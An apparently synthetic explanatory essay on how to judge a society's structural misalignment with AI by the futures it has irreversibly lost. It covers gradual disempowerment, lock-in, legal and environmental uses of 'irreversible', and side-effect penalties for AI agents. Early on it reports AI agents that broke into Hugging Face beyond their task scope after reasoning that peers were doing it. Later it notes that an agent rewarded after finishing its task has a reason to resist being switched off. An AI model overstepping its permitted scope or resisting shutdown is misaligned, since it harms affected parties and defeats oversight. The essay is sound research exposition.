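# Which Lost Options Count When Nearly Every Societal Change Is Irreversible

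## What does it mean to judge a society by the futures it has lost?

Structural misalignment occurs when a society and its AI systems are together heading somewhere its people would not choose to go, although no single system has that destination as its goal. The idea grew out of AI safety research, which for most of its history dealt with the narrower problem of individual machines pursuing the wrong objectives. If nobody holds the bad goal, an observer who thinks things have gone wrong has nothing obvious to point to. One possible criterion is that the society has permanently lost futures that were once open to it. But almost every social change permanently closes some future, so this criterion also needs an account of which losses matter.

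### Misalignment in one system and in many

A single AI system is aligned when it behaves as people intend or in keeping with what they value, and misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from that. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a recent case from 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the episode as a misalignment incident. One agent generated text classing the attack as outside the intended scope, followed by "task impossible, peers doing it" and the conclusion that the agent should continue.

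The diagnosis is possible because the task had a scope, which served as a target, and the agents went outside it. A target can be instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, a list Großmann takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. These can conflict, but once someone has picked one, whether a system meets it is at least a definite question. Großmann insists that people fix the target in advance, because with hindsight one can call almost any bad result unintended. If harm by itself proved misalignment, the word would cover any harmful failure, even though an aligned system can do damage by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

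A society has no such target. It consists of millions of people, the firms that employ and sell to them, the agencies that regulate those firms, and a growing number of AI systems working for all of these. Each part may have goals, but nobody has written down a goal for the whole, and nobody is in a position to hold one on its behalf.

Checking the parts one at a time doesn't help much either, because alignment, in Großmann's phrase, "does not compose". His plainest illustration is a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Software sends officers to the districts where it forecasts crime. More officers observe more crime, their observations go into the next forecast, and the software sends still more officers to the same districts. The study showed that this loop can run away and concentrate the police in one district, even when observed crime matches the true crime rate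 wherever police are present and no component is designed to do that.

Experiments with groups of AI agents provide similar evidence. In one by Shen and colleagues, which Großmann reports, organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. The underlying models had all been trained in the same ethical principles. Großmann concedes that none of these experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore support the claim that training each agent separately gives no assurance about how the group will behave, but they don't show that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

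### The gradual scenario

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a whole society might go wrong in this way. It applies "alignment" to economies, cultures and states as well as machines, using the word to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively.

On their account, these large systems serve people tolerably well at present because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. Labour receives around 60% of the United States' gross domestic product and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so an economy that neglected people would run short of workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes tend to be less responsive to those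 citizens, which gives some idea of what happens when the need weakens.

If AI systems take over most labour and most thinking, the second support disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken with it. They also expect trouble in one system to spread to the others. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion. Attempts to help may also backfire. A state that supports displaced workers by taxing AI profits ends up with citizens who depend on it but whom it no longer needs. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, a loss Kulveit and colleagues call "effectively irreversible".

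All of this could happen even if every AI system met its local specification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event.

This kind of drift would be hard to detect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators, including the share of output that goes to AI and the complexity of legislation, but they admit that many of these systems have no external reference point against which to measure alignment. Asking people whether they are getting what they want is not a safe substitute, because the systems also shape what people want. A society could therefore drift a long way while its members said they were satisfied. A 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X gives a small example of this influence. Switching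 on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

### From steering to lost options

With no trustworthy goal to compare a society's behaviour with, one can ask instead whether its people are still able to steer. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who also report the experiment on X, give this question some precision. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal, for them, is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. (The clause about foregone conclusions is there so that nobody counts as controlling the sunrise.)

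Humanity as a whole fits this definition awkwardly because it has no central authority or explicit objectives, and its aims emerge from the interaction of billions of people. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control at that scale as a collective capacity to "set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". Humanity has sometimes shown that capacity without anyone in charge. For example, scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

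Chin and colleagues are concerned with whether a loss of control is recoverable. Losing control is in itself ordinary. Commuters miss trains, governments lose elections, and life goes on. In the extreme case, the loss is permanent, and they describe it as foreclosing the "option space" within which humanity could realise its highest ideals.

People who cannot steer their society have only the future they are drifting towards, so a permanent loss of steering permanently shrinks the set of futures they could choose. The irreversibility criterion turns this symptom into a definition, under which a society is structurally misaligned to the extent that it has irreversibly lost futures it could once have chosen.

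This criterion is a reconstruction that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Chin and colleagues propose. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by what people want, and in their argument irreversibility makes a loss of influence a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues define control, not misalignment. The reconstruction also leaves out a qualification from each. Kulveit and colleagues worry about influence over *crucial* systems, and the option space in Chin and colleagues' extreme case is the one in which people could realise their *highest ideals*. The last step is the weakest logically, because the set of available futures shrinks when people lose the ability to steer, but it can also shrink for other reasons, including a deliberate and sensible choice by people who can still steer as well as before.

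The criterion does have one advantage, which is that it partly meets Großmann's demand for a target fixed in advance. Before a proposed change happens, people can ask which futures it would rule out, instead of waiting for harm and reasoning backwards.

### Two objections from the literature

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario that motivates the criterion. He finds Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh technologically deterministic, because in both, machines improve and society gives way. In his reading, both papers include only feedback that makes the risk worse and treat people as onlookers. He argues that people have resisted new technology before, citing the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–1812, the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American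 screenwriters who recently demanded rules on the use of AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", given how differently the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI.

Jedlička's charge about feedback is somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state might restrain the economy, or culture the state, and they argue that such rescues tend to shift the burden elsewhere. He is more persuasive on organised resistance, since they deal with revolt mainly by supposing that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. Most of his critique concerns how likely the slide is, but a society that had completed it would be no better off because it had been unlikely. His critique does bear on the criterion when it comes to permanence. If societies resist and sometimes reverse course, a claim that some future is gone for good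 needs much more support than an extrapolated trend.

A second objection concerns the criterion itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that permanent disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if people remained numerous and prosperous. But they point out that calling it one involves "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter", and about whose interests count. People hand over decisions all the time, often gladly, and measurement cannot show which of those transfers a society should mind. This seems right, and it means that the criterion cannot replace a dispute about values with a neutral count of what has disappeared.

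Sienicki and Sienicki add that showing a loss is permanent requires a reason why restoration would remain unavailable. Evidence that the loss is severe or has lasted a long time is not enough.

### Option, reachability and lock-in

Jedlička gives the width of railway track as an example of a decision that became hard to undo. Early British railway companies built to different gauges, so a train made for one line could not run on another. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled the matter. In the United States, more than twenty incompatible gauges were in use before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard.

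A *state* is how things stand at one time, such as which tracks lie where and what rolling stock the companies own. A *trajectory* is the course that states follow over time. The distinction matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a description of a state cannot by itself establish that anything is irreversible. Two countries might have identical track on the same day, but only one might have the money and ironworks to relay all of it. The same departure from an earlier gauge would be temporary for that country and perhaps permanent for the other.

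An *option* is a future state, or a future course of events, that a society could still bring about. In 1840, a British rail network built entirely to the broader gauge was an option. *Reachability* is whether, or how easily, people can bring about one state starting from another. Long after 1846, engineers could still have replaced the standard track with broad track, but each new mile of line made the job larger. If *R*(*s*) is the set of futures that a society can reach from state *s*, then a society that changes from *s* to *s′* loses an option *x* when *x* belongs to *R*(*s*) but not to *R*(*s′*). Because reachability comes in degrees, people have to decide how hard a future can be to reach and still belong to the set.

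*Lock-in* is a different idea. Its best-known definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century might shape the very long run, adopts the same definition. A feature of society is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with a much smaller set of outcomes that still have non-trivial probability. Before 1846 an informed observer might have given either gauge a fair chance of prevailing in Britain, but afterwards the broad gauge was unlikely to.

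A future is reachable if people could bring it about. Because the definition of lock-in concerns what is likely, a reachable future can still be locked out if nobody with the power to choose it will do so. Lock-in also has no precise threshold, as Forethought concedes, because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

In its simplest form, the criterion is the *plain irreversibility test*, which a change fails if it makes any earlier option permanently unavailable. The Gauge Act fails because it permanently ruled out a Britain with a broad-gauge network in 1850. Relaying every line later could not have restored that option, and passengers' gains from through trains do not affect the result. To be useful, the test needs a *filter*, a rule for deciding which lost options count against a change.

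Four candidate filters have support in AI safety or in neighbouring fields such as environmental economics and the philosophy of freedom. The literature does not seem to compare them as a set, so the grouping, like the criterion, is a reconstruction. The *value relevance* filter counts a lost option only if someone has reason to value it. The *correction ability* filter counts only damage to a society's capacity to notice a mistake, decide to change course and do so in time. The *broadly endorsed states* filter counts a loss only when it rules out states that people with differing values would accept by some stated standard. The *reversal cost* filter weighs each loss by the money, time, effort and harm it would take to regain the option or a close substitute.

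## Why does a plain irreversibility test condemn almost every change?

Every change rules out options tied to a particular time, as the Gauge Act ruled out a broad-gauge Britain in 1850. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gives an everyday example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never get those working hours back, because time runs in only one direction. All losses are irreversible in this sense, so Sunstein calls the idea unhelpful.

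### The argument in steps

Applied to a society, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Whenever a society makes a change, it could have used the same people, money and land for something else at that time.
2. Nobody can go back and do the other thing, so it is permanently unavailable.
3. By the plain test, a change is bad if it makes any earlier option permanently unavailable.
4. So every change that a society makes is bad.

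The railway example generalizes. As before, *R*(*s*) is the set of futures reachable from state *s*, with each option treated as a dated course of events. If the society can do *a* or *b* but not both, *R*(*s*) contains some courses that begin with *a* and others that begin with *b*. Once the society has done *a*, it loses every course that begins with *b*, whatever *a* and *b* are. It loses nothing only if it could do just one thing to begin with. Only changes that had no alternative therefore pass the test, which is an awkward result for a test meant to protect choice.

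Hardly anyone defends the test in quite this form, but some people have come close. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the "reversibility maxim" of Holmes Rolston, a pioneer of environmental ethics. Rolston held that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that would leave them unable to restore it if they later wished to. The condition about later wishes softens the rule a little, because it directs attention to earlier states that somebody might want back.

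The obvious reply is that Jones can work tomorrow. Sunstein accepts this, and says that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough. If the government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody will use that land for anything else in May, but a later government can still replace or remove the highway. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, argues that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids the objection that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible.

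So the second step holds for every change only if options are defined partly by when they occur. Ignoring dates lets many changes pass the test, and is often reasonable, since few people mind losing a future only because of its exact date. But sometimes the date matters. For example, medicine that arrives after a patient's death is a different option from medicine that arrives in time. Deciding when the date matters requires judging what the option was good for, and the plain test was supposed to work without such judgements.

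### Doing nothing

Sunstein's other example concerns inaction. If the authorities delay an oil project in Alaska by five years, people will not have the oil when they otherwise would have had it. A society loses options whether it makes a change or declines it, so the test forbids both decisions if it applies to both.

Climate policy is a more realistic example. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence allows a build-up that later governments may be unable to undo. A government that cuts emissions now spends capital that it cannot recover, and may also push its country towards nuclear power, which carries its own risk of irreversible harm. Sunstein concludes that the losses from climate change justify cutting emissions despite these irreversible losses. He bases this on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, neither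 of which is part of the plain test.

This resembles a familiar complaint about precautionary principles, which are rules for acting against possible harms before they are proven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics say that such rules paralyse decisions. In the worst case, a principle requires people both to ban an activity and not to ban it.

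A defender could exempt inaction by taking the present state of affairs as the baseline for comparison and counting only the options that a deliberate change removes, but the criterion would then miss the gradual structural misalignment it was supposed to identify. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens lose their influence without any government deciding to disempower them. A government may just let firms keep replacing workers, year after year, until the citizens have no influence left, and the exemption would excuse it.

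### Three senses of one word

The plain test sounds sensible despite its odd results partly because people use "irreversible" in several ways. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Manson (2007) distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. For each, he asks what sort of thing the word applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

In thermodynamics, irreversibility is a descriptive concept. Heat passes from a cup of tea into a cool room and doesn't come back unaided. The physicist Max Planck held that the second law of thermodynamics expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes, a view Uffink discusses in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*. Buhr and colleagues call the concept neutral in this setting. Since it applies to everything that happens, good or bad, it can't single out the changes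 a society should regret.

The medical sense of "irreversible" is best read as partly a value judgment. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that the patient will not return to health, which is a standard as well as a condition. A permanent cure may be just as hard to undo, but few doctors would warn a patient that it was irreversible.

The economic sense of irreversibility is mostly descriptive, at least for investment. Sunstein explains that economists call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover its cost. Advertising spending is irreversible in this sense, and buying office computers is irreversible to a degree, because they usually resell for much less than they cost. Buying bonds is reversible. An office manager can usually tell whether a purchase is reversible by looking up the resale price, without judging whether it was a good idea.

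In the plain test, "irreversible" suggests injury, as it does in medicine, but the word applies to every event, as it does in thermodynamics. After discussions with Manson, the legal scholar Ruhl (2007) similarly objects in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* that "irreversibility" has become a buzzword in environmental debates, where people usually present it as something bad, although it is normatively neutral in the theory of complex systems. He says all systems are irreversible in the strict sense, so the practical question is how hard it would be to return a disturbed system to *approximately* the same course.

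### How environmental scientists use it

Buhr and colleagues provide the best evidence of how loosely researchers use the word "irreversible". They screened the full text of 996 natural science articles on human-caused environmental change. Irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive part in the research in 91 articles, published between 1997 and 2023, and 68 of these (74.7%) gave no explicit definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and more than a third of these contained a warning. It seems researchers often use "irreversible" to raise an alarm without saying exactly what it means.

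The figures don't show how social scientists use the term, because Buhr and colleagues deliberately left out work that treats societies and ecosystems as one system. They also acknowledge that specialists, such as glaciologists, may share an implicit definition and feel no need to write it down. But someone who uses the word to judge a whole society can't rely on that implicit definition.

The review distinguishes *categorical* from *relative* irreversibility. A change is categorically irreversible if it cannot be reversed, technically or in principle, as when a species goes extinct. It is relatively irreversible if it cannot be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, though it might reverse over a longer period. Buhr and colleagues reproduce a relative definition from the latest glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, under which a disturbed state is irreversible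 on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

The plain test fails in either sense. If options are not tied to dates, few social changes are categorically irreversible, though the death of the last speaker of an unrecorded language may be one. A society whose people had lost all influence might still recover it by some unlikely route after several centuries, so the categorical sense would probably exclude the disaster that the criterion was meant to describe.

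The relative sense would cover that case, but someone has to choose the timescale. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000. A loss that takes 300 years to repair is irreversible on the first horizon but reversible on the second. The choice is also partly ethical. An ice sheet that melts may form again on a geological timescale, but species that die out in the meantime will not return, so anyone who calls the melting reversible has treated those species as dispensable. Buhr and colleagues think citizens should deliberate democratically about the relevant horizon.

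### Practically irreversible change

A weaker notion of irreversibility, developed for thinking about AI, avoids the absurd conclusions about afternoons. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) aims to clarify what people mean by saying that AI could transform society. It starts from Aviel Verbruggen's definition, under which a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, it is impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent.

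Since nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, the test covers *practically irreversible* change instead. A societal change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time the change has occurred.

Many changes pass the test under this definition. A new tax rate passes because the next government can repeal it, and the highway in upstate New York passes too. If the plain test counted only practically irreversible losses, it would no longer condemn every change and would at least be worth debating.

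The test still rules out too many changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main example is electricity. They say that trying to get rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and international trade depend on it. A society that could once choose to go on living without electric power can no longer return to that way of life without a disaster, so the option is gone for practical purposes and electrification fails the test. Yet most people would regard electric light and refrigeration as improvements, and electricity is hard to remove partly because it does so much good. Useful changes tend to become hard to reverse because people build their lives around them.

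Electricity is not an isolated case. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformation:

- narrow change, as when nuclear weapons altered warfare;
- change across most important aspects of life, as with electricity or the internal combustion engine;
- radical change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put practically irreversible change at the core of all three of their levels of transformative AI, so any technology that transforms society in their sense will close some option for practical purposes. A test that forbids practically irreversible change would therefore forbid all such technologies, from electric light to nuclear weapons. They don't propose this test, because they use irreversibility to describe how deep a change goes and leave open whether it is welcome.

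The same notion of irreversibility also leaves out some things that people mind. A footnote excludes racial and gender bias in AI systems from the levels of transformation, on the grounds that humanity has made much progress against such bias and can therefore reverse it to a significant degree. This is a sensible way to classify transformations, but it would be a perverse way to find out what is wrong with a society, because it would count electric light against the society but not racial bias.

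Practical irreversibility can also be temporary. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that advanced AI might let people undo changes they had thought practically irreversible. If so, a change could fail the test in one decade and pass it in the next, even if everyone's opinion of it stayed the same.

### Damage and disclosure in the law

Lawmakers have dealt with irreversibility for decades, and they rarely let it decide a question alone. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The United Nations climate convention and a San Francisco ordinance describe such threats in almost the same words.

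Because of the "or", a threat of irreversible damage is enough even if the damage is slight. The second condition is that the change must be "damage", meaning that it makes something worse, so officials must judge the result before the principle applies. Sunstein thinks an irreversible change must also be of a certain magnitude to justify special precautions. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, combines the two conditions by making the seriousness of a threat depend on how much harm it could do and on whether people regard the damage as reversible.

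American courts follow a similar pattern when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until the court decides the case. The plaintiff must show that "irreparable harm" is likely without the order. According to Sunstein, irreparability alone is not enough, because the harm must also be serious.

The US National Environmental Policy Act is the law closest to the plain test. In the wording Sunstein quoted in 2008, it requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. The phrase does not mention damage, so an agency planning a road through a pristine area must describe what the road would use up, even if everybody wants the road.

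Such a broad rule is workable because the Act requires only disclosure. Officials prepare a statement of the environmental effects while they can still change their minds, and may then go ahead with the project. A list of everything irreversible helps them decide, even if most of the entries turn out not to matter. If every irreversible effect ruled out the choice that caused it, officials could neither build the road nor decide against it.

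### Counting only large or permanent losses

A defender of the test could give up on small cases and say that only large or permanent losses count. Permanence does no work here, because the test required it from the start. Someone who loses a wisdom tooth has lost it for good, as Sunstein points out, but wisdom teeth don't need special precautions. He suggests that irreversibility usually acts as an amplifier, making a harm weigh more the longer it lasts. In that case, people need to know how bad the loss was before they can work out how much its permanence adds. (He also thinks that irreversibility can matter because people will learn more later, or because the thing lost is qualitatively distinctive, but both reasons concern what an option is worth.)

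To judge irreversible losses by size, people must first choose a measure of size, and for forests that choice depends on what they think forests are for. Sunstein contrasts an extremely small forest that has no wildlife with a large one that has plenty, and says that only the loss of the large one is serious. His comparison is easy because the larger forest also has more animals. Suppose instead that loggers must clear either a vast plantation with few animals or a small wood that shelters the last colony of a butterfly species. Clearing the plantation would destroy more hectares of forest, but clearing the wood would wipe out a species.

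A whole society does not even have an obvious equivalent of hectares. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the size of a transformation by its breadth (how many aspects of life it touches) and its extremity (how great the changes are for their time). To illustrate radical transformation, they plot average world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, treating both as measures of human progress. Both rise sharply with the industrial revolution, which they also credit with raising quality of life. If size meant breadth and extremity, a defender could excuse a new keyboard layout but would have to condemn the industrial revolution. Breadth and extremity also measure how much changed, not how much people lost.

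A direct count of lost options depends on how finely one divides them. "A broad-gauge Britain" could count as one option or as many thousands, one for each possible arrangement of lines and stations. It is also unclear whether the count should subtract gains. Electrification closed off one way of living and made telephones possible, so "large" might refer to all the options people lost or to losses minus gains.

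## Can lost options be counted without judging their worth?

AI safety researchers met the same difficulty in the late 2010s, on a much smaller scale, when they tried to stop simulated robots from breaking things. If a programmer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The programmer could add penalties for broken vases, scratched tables and trampled flowers, but the list would never be complete.

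Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would work without such a list. (The results below come from the paper's 2019 revision.) An intact vase can end up on the table, on the floor or in pieces, but a broken one stays broken, so a robot that breaks it reduces the number of states the room can still reach. If counting those lost states could replace judging what a vase is worth, a similar count might measure how much a society has lost.

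Researchers call a penalty of this kind an *impact measure*. At each step, the agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state and *s′* is the baseline state used for comparison. (In the railway example, the prime marked the state after a change.) The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s′*, and *β* sets how heavily that deviation weighs against the task. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that would break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one, but would walk around a vase. With a suitable *β*, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by a shortcut.

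### From one lost state to many

The building block of these measures is the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*. Unlike the set *R*(*s*) in the railway example, it is a number between 0 and 1:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*ᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The maximum is taken over all the policies (rules for choosing actions) that the agent could follow. The discount factor *γ* is greater than 0 and at most 1. If *γ* is 1, *R* is the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach *y*. If *γ* is less than 1, slower routes score lower, so *R* also depends on how quickly the agent can get there.

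The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s′*). With *γ* at 1 and no randomness, it is 0 if the agent can get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't. This is close to the plain irreversibility test and has a similar fault, because an agent that breaks one vase and an agent that breaks a hundred both score 1. Once the agent has done one irreversible thing, it has no reason to avoid doing more, which Krakovna (2018), writing for general readers in *AI Safety*, calls the "what the hell effect".

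*Relative reachability* compares the two states by everything that the agent can reach from each:

(1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all states, and |*S*| is the number of states. The loss for each state *x* is how much harder *x* is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, or zero if *x* has become easier to reach. The penalty is the average of these losses.

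Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three of the four states and scores 0.75. The unreachability measure gives 1 in either case.

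Their experiments showed the difference in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. The agent can't restore the original arrangement on either path, because even after pushing the box to the right, it is on the wrong side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner, as did agents with no penalty, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path.

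These results are averages over twenty runs, and they show each penalty at its best. For each one, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* and kept the value that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. An agent in an unfamiliar setting would have no such score to help it choose *β*.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a broader measure, *attainable utility*, in 2019. It replaces the list of states with a set of goals, each written as a reward function *r*:

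(1/*n*) Σ |*V*ᵣ(*s′*) − *V*ᵣ(*s*)|

*V*ᵣ(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if *r* were its goal, and *n* is the number of goals. The vertical bars mean that a change counts whether it makes a goal easier or harder to achieve. This penalty also kept the box out of the corner.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures have the same general form:

Σ *w*ₓ · *f*(*V*ₓ(*s′*) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

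Each *x* is a source of value, such as a state to reach or a goal to pursue. *V*ₓ(*s*) is how well the agent can do by that standard from *s*, the function *f* determines how gains and losses count, and *w*ₓ is the weight that *x* receives. The weights determine which options count. A weight of zero excludes an option, and a large weight can make one option count for more than a hundred others. Relative reachability gives every state the weight 1/|*S*|, which is itself a judgement that every state in *S* matters equally.

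### Ten futures or twenty-nine

Suppose ten futures are open to a society. Change A closes one of them, in which most people work on small farms. Change B closes six of the other nine. The society cannot return to its old state after either change, and that state is not one of the ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, an open future has a reachability of 1 and a closed one 0.

Unreachability gives both changes the maximum score. Relative reachability gives A 1/10 and B 6/10, so B looks six times worse. But if someone splits the farming future into twenty variants by main crop, the list grows to 29 futures, of which A closes 20 and B closes 6.

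| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, ten futures | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Relative reachability, twenty-nine futures | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The ranking has reversed even though the society and the changes are the same. One could restore the original ranking by giving each variant a twentieth of the single farming future's weight, which brings A back to 0.1. But this treats the variants as versions of one future. A wine grower and a rice farmer might see the variants as different ways of life, and the formula gives no way to determine whether they are right.

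The same problem arises with the vases, without any relabelling. If a room contains many breakable things and the agent can break each one independently, any given thing is intact in half of all possible states. Breaking it therefore scores 0.5, whether it is a cheap vase or an irreplaceable manuscript. Breaking ten things scores 0.999, and breaking a hundred scores barely more.

Choosing a natural level of description doesn't solve this. In their literature review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, so a measure has to ignore most changes. They argue against counting only changes to large objects like mountains and planets, using an example in which an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, noticeably shift the planets' orbits. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being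 would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans.

Victoria Krakovna reached a similar view in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She suggested describing states as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. If people care whether a vase is red or green, the description should include its colour, but it can leave out the positions of its molecules. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing what people care about before counting lost options.

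Krakovna and colleagues also sketch a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close to a state. Under this version, a society that could no longer have its old railway network but could build a very similar one would lose only a little. Someone must still define "similar", though. Partial credit also wouldn't help with the farms, because A closes all twenty variants.

### The choice of baseline

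The score also depends on *s′*. An obvious choice is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so once the diner eats, some states that were reachable at the start no longer are. Agents that used this baseline with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it.

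Unreachability did not cause this interference in the revised experiments, although Krakovna's 2018 article had reported that a reversibility penalty did. No action could restore the starting state, so the agent's penalty was always at the maximum and gave it no reason to save the sushi. Krakovna later described this on AXRP as an artefact of the gridworld.

The *inaction* baseline avoids the problem by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for allowing it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Some agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back, because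 the vase breaks in the baseline and a rescued vase is therefore a deviation. Offsetting occurred with every penalty that counted gains as well as losses. Relative reachability avoided it when *γ* was 1 and only losses counted, because lifting the vase off the belt does not permanently remove any option.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. An agent could exploit this baseline by causing delayed harm, so the measure also simulates what would follow if the agent stopped acting after that step. Agents that combined this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility behaved well in the box, sushi and vase worlds.

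Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argued against the stepwise measure. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise measure includes this predicted damage in the penalty for opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no further reason to prevent it. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house whose door stayed shut, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

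Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is welcome because opening the door was only a means to something else, whereas saving the vase on the belt was the point of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that an agent has a reason to resist being switched off if it keeps earning reward after finishing. They consider the problem unsolved and call for a new baseline.

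### What would it mean for a society to do nothing?

In a gridworld, doing nothing is an action in which the agent stays in its square for a step. Outside a gridworld, doing nothing is hard to define even for a single machine. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent driving that car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the baseline, in which the agent does nothing, already includes the crash.

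A society has even less of a default. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, hospitals and food supplies would soon fail, and almost any policy would look harmless by comparison. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of AI agents that people can still restrain, similarly treats total shutdown as an extreme baseline, because it satisfies any limit on risk but provides none of the service people wanted from the system.

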